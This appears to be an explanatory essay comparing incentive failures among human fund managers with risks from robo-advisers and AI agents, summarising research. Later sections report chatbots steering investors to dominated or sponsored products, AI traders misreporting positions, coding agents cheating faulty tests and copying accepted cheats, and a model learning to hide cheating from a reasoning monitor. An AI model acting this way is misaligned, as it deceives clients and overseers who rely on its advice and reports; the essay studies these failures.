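Common measures of performance are easy to game because they treat volatility as the whole of risk. As Maillard (2017) explains in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, managers can exploit this by taking risks that volatility does not capture. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that gaming can greatly improve a manager's score even when trading is expensive. They propose a measure that averages how much a risk-averse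 investor would value each period's return. For yearly returns it is

score = ln(average of gᵗ^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

Here gᵗ is the growth of a dollar in the fund in year t divided by its growth in cash, and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk, which is greater than 1. The score is roughly the steady yearly return above cash that the investor would find as attractive as the fund's actual record.

Suppose one fund beats cash by 1% every year, and a second beats it by 5% for nine years and then trails it by 35%. Over ten years, both average 1% a year. With ρ = 3, the steady fund scores 1.0%. The second scores 4.9% after nine years but −2.6% after ten, because the formula gives large losses much more weight than gains of the same size. A manager without superior information cannot expect to raise the score by selling options or by changing the fund's risk after a good start.

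This is consistent with Foster and Young's result, because a score can fall as far as necessary after a disaster, while a pay contract can take from a manager only what she owns. But until a disaster happens, an imitator with five good years and no bad ones still gets an excellent score, so the measure works best for ranking many funds over periods that include some crashes.

### Side effects of benchmarks on the whole market

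A contract can be sensible for one client and still harm others. *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2023) models managers who can earn extra returns, for instance by lending out shares, but who alone put in the time this takes. A client therefore gives the manager a share of the return and subtracts part of the benchmark's return from her pay. This protects her from general market movements, so she is willing to hold more shares.

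When every client gives its manager a share of returns and ties pay to a benchmark, managers' combined purchases push up share prices and lower future returns. Each manager then gains less from holding shares but has as much work to do, so each client's contract becomes less effective. Clients ignore this effect because a single contract has almost no influence on prices. A planner who accounted for it would choose less benchmarking and give managers a smaller share of returns.

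In an extreme case where funds own the whole market, they cannot collectively own more shares than exist, however strong their incentives. The contracts therefore raise prices without increasing the total extra return. Existing shareholders who plan to sell gain from the higher prices, while people still saving for retirement pay more for their shares.

Benchmarks may also affect which businesses get money. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2021), in *The benchmark inclusion subsidy*, argue that managers hold some shares of every company in their benchmark, however risky it is, which makes new investment cheaper for that company than for an identical one outside the index. They estimate the advantage at 0.94 percentage points, based partly on institutions owning 83% of the shares of S&P 500 companies but 67% of the whole market. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions, but they cite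 evidence of a similar effect in bond markets, where companies in emerging markets cut their borrowing costs by about a percentage point when they issue bonds that qualify for a major index.

Benchmarking's effect on prices is more certain than the case for reducing it. Michael Sockin and Mindy Xiaolan studied a market in which managers must pay for information about companies, and concluded that a planner would want more benchmarking and stronger incentives. The right amount of benchmarking therefore depends partly on whether benchmarked managers spend their time on research or on work such as lending shares.

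## Robo-advisers and AI agents

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks savers about their goals and tolerance for risk, then uses an algorithm to choose and rebalance a portfolio. Clients can influence a human manager by changing the manager's pay, but they cannot do this with an algorithm. The firm that sets the algorithm still has to make money, so its choices can create a conflict of interest. The same is true of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and take actions for someone, but they may also behave in ways that nobody at the firm intended.

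### Schwab's cash allocations

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. The service kept part of each client's portfolio in cash and moved it to Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

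Suppose the nurse's $125,000 includes 10% in cash that pays 0.5%, when a low-risk bond fund would pay 3%. She gives up 2.5% on $12,500, or about $312 a year. An advisory fee of 0.25% would cost her the same, but she would see it. If the bank lends her cash at 2.5%, it earns $250 a year after paying her interest.

From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would lower returns at the same level of risk under most market conditions. Schwab had set the amount partly to make up for not charging a fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

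Schwab said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide the revenue (Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022)). The exchange could have been fair, since clients have to pay for the service somehow, but clients who thought the cash was there for their benefit could not judge the price. A judge had dismissed a class action alleging that clients missed up to $500 million in gains, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*.

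A firm can also profit by filling portfolios with its own funds. If its index fund charges 0.20% and a rival's identical fund charges 0.05%, the choice costs the nurse about $188 a year. Trustees of workplace plans have similarly favoured their own companies' funds. An algorithm makes the bias easier to find, because an auditor can compare every fund it picks with the cheapest equivalent.

### What robo-advisers do for clients

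Robo-advisers can still leave clients better off. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) had people in the UK manage £50 in hypothetical assets for ten weeks. Some invested alone, some received an algorithm's recommendations, and others had the recommendations carried out automatically unless they objected. Automatic investing was worth almost £7.50 more to participants than investing alone, after allowing for their dislike of risk. By the last week, 38% of those investing alone held only cash, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those with automatic investing.

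The algorithm in the experiment knew the odds for every asset and had no conflict of interest, so real services will probably help less. But field evidence also suggests that they help. Lambrecht and colleagues cite work by Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus, who found that clients of a robo-adviser moved from individual shares and active funds into cheap index funds. Michael Reher and Stanislav Sokolinski found that when a bank lowered the minimum balance for its robo-adviser, middle-class savers who gained access held more diversified portfolios with higher expected returns.

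Automatic investing helped most because people tend to keep default settings. For the same reason, few clients are likely to change a default that benefits the firm.

### Chatbots told to steer

Chatbots based on large language models can also argue for a product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. Investors chose how much to put in each period before they saw the fees. The better fund depended on that amount:

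| Invested each period | Left after fees, first fund | Left after fees, second fund |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 |
| 100 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 |

Index growth multiplies both funds' results equally, so the worse fund was a dominated product whatever the index did. The researchers told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Human advisers also had to promote one of the funds, and received a £2.50 commission if the investor chose it. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

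| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Lay people on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional advisers on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |

The chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It was clearly more persuasive than lay advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received professional advice, and the gap between the chatbot and professionals when promoting the worse fund could be due to chance.

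The chatbot recommended the worse fund because the researchers had told it to, not because it couldn't compare fees. When they asked the same model to identify the better fund, it was right 99% of the time.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. This disclosure made no measurable difference. But it did not reveal which fund paid the bonus, so investors could not tell which way to adjust.

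In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that only showed those books first, the share was about the same, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2%. Labelling the sponsored books and warning participants in advance lowered it to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but participants were worse at identifying the promoted books.

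Sponsored novels are not necessarily worse, so this experiment measures influence but not harm. In both studies, the models were also told to steer users, so the results show what a firm could do with a chatbot, but not that models favour sponsors without such instructions.

Even a mild instruction may be enough to bias an AI agent's advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which a travel assistant's instructions mentioned a sponsorship agreement with some airlines. Ten freely available models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Savers could try the same with funds, but they would first have to suspect a conflict, and the table would need the right measures of cost and risk.

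### Advice without a sponsor

By default, chatbots give many people reasonable financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's replies throughout their lives. More than 99% would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone over 30 would have a sizeable savings buffer. Most would be closer to what economic theory recommends than they are now. The advice was weaker on how to adjust to losing a job and how to spend savings in retirement.

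Personal advice is harder to get right. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investments. They estimated which facts about the clients best predicted the recommended portfolios. The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, while income carried little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, relied on the facts more evenly.

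A single questionnaire answer is an unreliable basis for a portfolio because people answer differently on different days. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used households' repeated answers to a question about risk. For households whose answer had changed, switching only that answer in the request moved the share of stocks that models recommended by 24 to 35 percentage points. Repeating an identical request to a model moved the share by at most 4.2 points on average.

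The choice of model matters too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios described by expected return and volatility. They scored each portfolio as

score = expected return − β × risk

and estimated the β that best explained each model's choices. Every model disliked risk, but β varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 for a model from Alibaba to 0.0114 for one from Mistral. It also varied within laboratories, at about 0.007 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.004 for its smaller version, so the developer's name is a poor guide.

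A client who gives an agent a broad mandate without specifying how much risk to take may get the model's default level of risk. Canadian advisers similarly gave clients portfolios that resembled the advisers' own. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which two leading models received identical information and gave different recommendations. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations reached participants' final portfolios. If an agent traded without asking the client, all of the difference could reach the portfolio.

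Buchanan and Foster also found that the models consistently rejected portfolios that offered less return for more risk. This makes it less likely that an uninstructed model would recommend an obviously dominated product, although the costs of real products can be much harder to see than two numbers on a menu.

### Which human failures could carry over

The conditions behind the failures in fund management offer a way to predict where AI agents could go wrong under broad mandates.

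| Failure | Condition behind it | Whether an AI agent meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission-driven advice | Someone who controls the advice gains more from some products | Yes, if the firm running the agent does |
| Gambling for a bonus | Good results bring more reward than bad results take away | Only if training or selection works this way |
| Managed reports | The agent supplies the figures by which others judge it | Often, because agents report on their own work |
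| Herding | Agents share information and incentives, or copy each other | Yes, if they share a model or see each other's work |
| Losses between layers | Each layer passes on an incomplete instruction | Yes, if people or agents delegate to other agents |

The prediction for commissions is that AI advice will favour products that pay the firm, unless law or reputation restrains it. The experiments support this when the firm explicitly instructs the model to favour those products, but they do not test models trained to maximise sales. Such a model might learn to favour profitable products without a written instruction that an auditor could find, but this too is a prediction.

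AI agents are not paid bonuses, but the way firms choose them can create the same bias towards risk. Suppose a firm tries 100 trading agents with no skill and keeps the one with the best year. The winner will typically beat the benchmark by about 12.5 percentage points if each agent has a tracking error of 5%, and by about 25 points if each has a tracking error of 10%. If the firm tests both kinds together, the winner will almost certainly be one of the riskier agents. Choosing agents by their returns should therefore select for risk, as hiring human managers by their returns can.

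Some models do respond to rewards that researchers describe to them. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let an agent either keep a reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a cost k to uncover a danger facing another agent. Uncovering it earned the team 1 point, of which the agent received a share α. Helping therefore paid the agent only if

α > 0.35 + k

With a cost of 0.10, the agent needed more than 45% of the team's reward to gain from helping. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own score, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. But when Fable 5 played the full game without scripted partners and with a cost of 0.15, it uncovered the danger in only 5.6% of cases. The results show that private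 rewards can affect a model's choices, but not that a model has a fixed character. The game did not test financial risk-taking.

### Managed reports and gamed tests

Human managers have smoothed valuations and window-dressed their holdings when clients relied on the managers' own reports. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) gave two AI traders a similar opportunity in a simulated trading firm. The traders reported their positions to an AI manager that could not see their actual holdings. They misreported in only 4 of 1,200 decisions when the manager divided capital according to these reports, and in 23 when the reports could not affect capital.

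This is evidence against the idea that an AI agent will lie whenever it can. The evidence is limited because all the agents ran on one model, Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers did not establish that the agents would have gained by lying.

Models have cheated much more often when honest work could not pass a test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Adding one sentence, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

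The two studies may differ because Zhang and colleagues' traders could report truthfully and still receive capital, while Vaid's agents could not pass honestly. Among mutual funds, too, suspected window dressers tended to have weak records. If so, misleading reports should be most common when an agent cannot meet its target honestly, such as when a client demands 8% a year with almost no risk.

Malenfant's study also includes a success that depended on a flaw in the test. The option that looked most attractive was always the dangerous one, and an automatic method for improving prompts produced a prompt that exploited this pattern. The team success of Meta's Muse Spark rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model almost stopped paying to check for danger. Success fell to 12.5% when the researchers removed the pattern and to zero when they reversed it. A client who saw only the perfect score could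 not have known about the flaw, just as a client who sees only returns cannot identify Foster and Young's imitator before the disaster.

### Herding among copies

Fund managers herd partly to protect their careers. AI agents can make the same choices simply because they run on the same model. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how many independent opinions remain when millions of clients use a few models:

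independent opinions = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the part of each opinion that depends on the individual client, and ρ is the part of the models' views that is common to all of them. H measures how concentrated clients are among providers, and equals 1 if everyone uses the same one. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the result is about 2.0. If clients were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, it would rise only to 3.5. The value of H comes from general chatbot use, which may differ from use by investors. Using figures for business customers instead gives a result of 2.7.

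In Kohli's simulation, however, shared opinions mostly led agents to crowd into the same shares, which moved money from one company to another rather than causing general market falls. General selling came from automatic rules that cut risk when prices became volatile and traded immediately. In bad periods, agents with such rules pushed the market down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as a traditional robo-adviser that reviewed each client about once a month. Using more providers did not reduce this effect, but combining varied rules, trades spread over several days and a limit on the agents' share of trading cut it by 63%.

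These figures are predictions from a model, but the mechanism has a precedent. In October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in portfolio-insurance programs, which followed formulas that required selling as prices fell.

Agents can also copy each other's cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents that saw their neighbours' code, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

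The behaviour was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating when the system had not accepted the cheat. In one test, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

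Vaid's tasks all involved programming, so applying the results to finance is a prediction. If investment agents can see which reports their client accepted from other agents, they may copy a single misleading valuation that passes review.

### Instructions passed down the chain

A pension plan's goals become narrower as trustees, consultants and managers pass them on. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shorter chain, in which a client instructs a wealth manager who instructs an AI system. Although the system followed its instructions exactly, it broke the client's requirement for ready cash in two of eight cases when the manager left out some of the client's future bills. Four choices changed when the manager misstated how to weigh the client's interests against the firm's.

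The manager's interests can affect the result even when the instruction is complete. Kurz and colleagues told the system to maximise a weighted mix of the client's and the manager's gains. In six cases it chose a more expensive service than the one best for the client. The client lost between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. A reviewer could at least read these weights, which is harder when a human manager weighs the same interests privately.

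AI agents may pressure each other in ways their messages don't reveal. In Zhang and colleagues' firm, only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to cut a trader's capital. Yet when the researchers told the firm's founder, another AI agent above the manager, that performance would have consequences, the average gap between the two traders' capital grew from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2. Much of the increase came from one level of pressure, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a supervisor would need to check how the manager divided the capital as well as what the agents wrote.

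### Where the comparison breaks down

A commission ban works on a human adviser by changing what she gains. An AI adviser has no salary or career, so a ban could affect it only by changing what the firm tells or trains it to do. If the conflict of interest comes from a written instruction, the firm could change the instruction, and therefore the advice, the same day. Human advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds may take years to change their minds.

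A single mistake can also affect more clients when they all use the same model. If 1,000 human advisers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 clients use copies of one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of them receives bad advice and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but a regulator who checked a few of the model's clients each year could find no errors until a year when every client received bad advice.

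Firms can keep complete records of what an AI agent read, wrote and traded, while most conversations between brokers and clients leave little trace. Researchers can also give an agent thousands of invented clients, which would be impossible with undercover visits to human advisers. This makes biased advice easier to detect, but investment skill remains hard to measure, because a thousand copies of an agent trading through the same year still provide only one year of market history. Testing the agent on older market data helps little if its model learned what happened next during training.

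An AI agent's written explanations are less reliable than records of its actions. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model partly for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its written reasoning.

Developers can change a model's behaviour more directly than an employer can change a person's. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small model to have a β of 0.0045, and its β was 0.00456 on choices it had not seen. Developers could therefore set a model to match a client's risk tolerance and measure the result. But the retraining used simple choices with a known target, and nobody can write down a target for everything a broad mandate covers. Baker and colleagues' result suggests that retraining against a poor measure can also teach a model concealment.

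### Fiduciary standards for software

Agency law addresses incomplete instructions by imposing a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that developers have given this duty too little attention. Their example is a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the firm running the agent has a deal with the seller. The agent may have stayed within the user's $500 limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

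The law can fine or imprison human agents, but not software. According to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where he is a professor, Lo makes a similar point about AI advisers and argues that a duty to act in the client's interest has no force without accountability. The firm can still pay, however, as Schwab's subsidiaries did. Cases will be harder when one company builds the model, another gives it instructions and a third sells the products.

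Ross and Lo's evidence on risk tolerance suggests that models may fall short on the duty of care. In a separate paper, they compare how language models and traditional robo-advisers could meet the duties of care and loyalty (Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026)). They propose research on explicit ethical standards, software that checks compliance, and rules that developers and regulators would design together, but they do not establish that any current model meets a fiduciary standard.

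Early tests of AI agents' loyalty are limited. In April 2026, the Loyal Agents project ran GPT-4o mini through 40 consumer scenarios, and an AI judge passed it in 33. Only two of the scenarios tested resistance to conflicts of interest, and the model passed both. A stronger test would present the same client to the model hundreds of times, change only which of two otherwise identical funds pays the firm, and count how often the recommendation changes.
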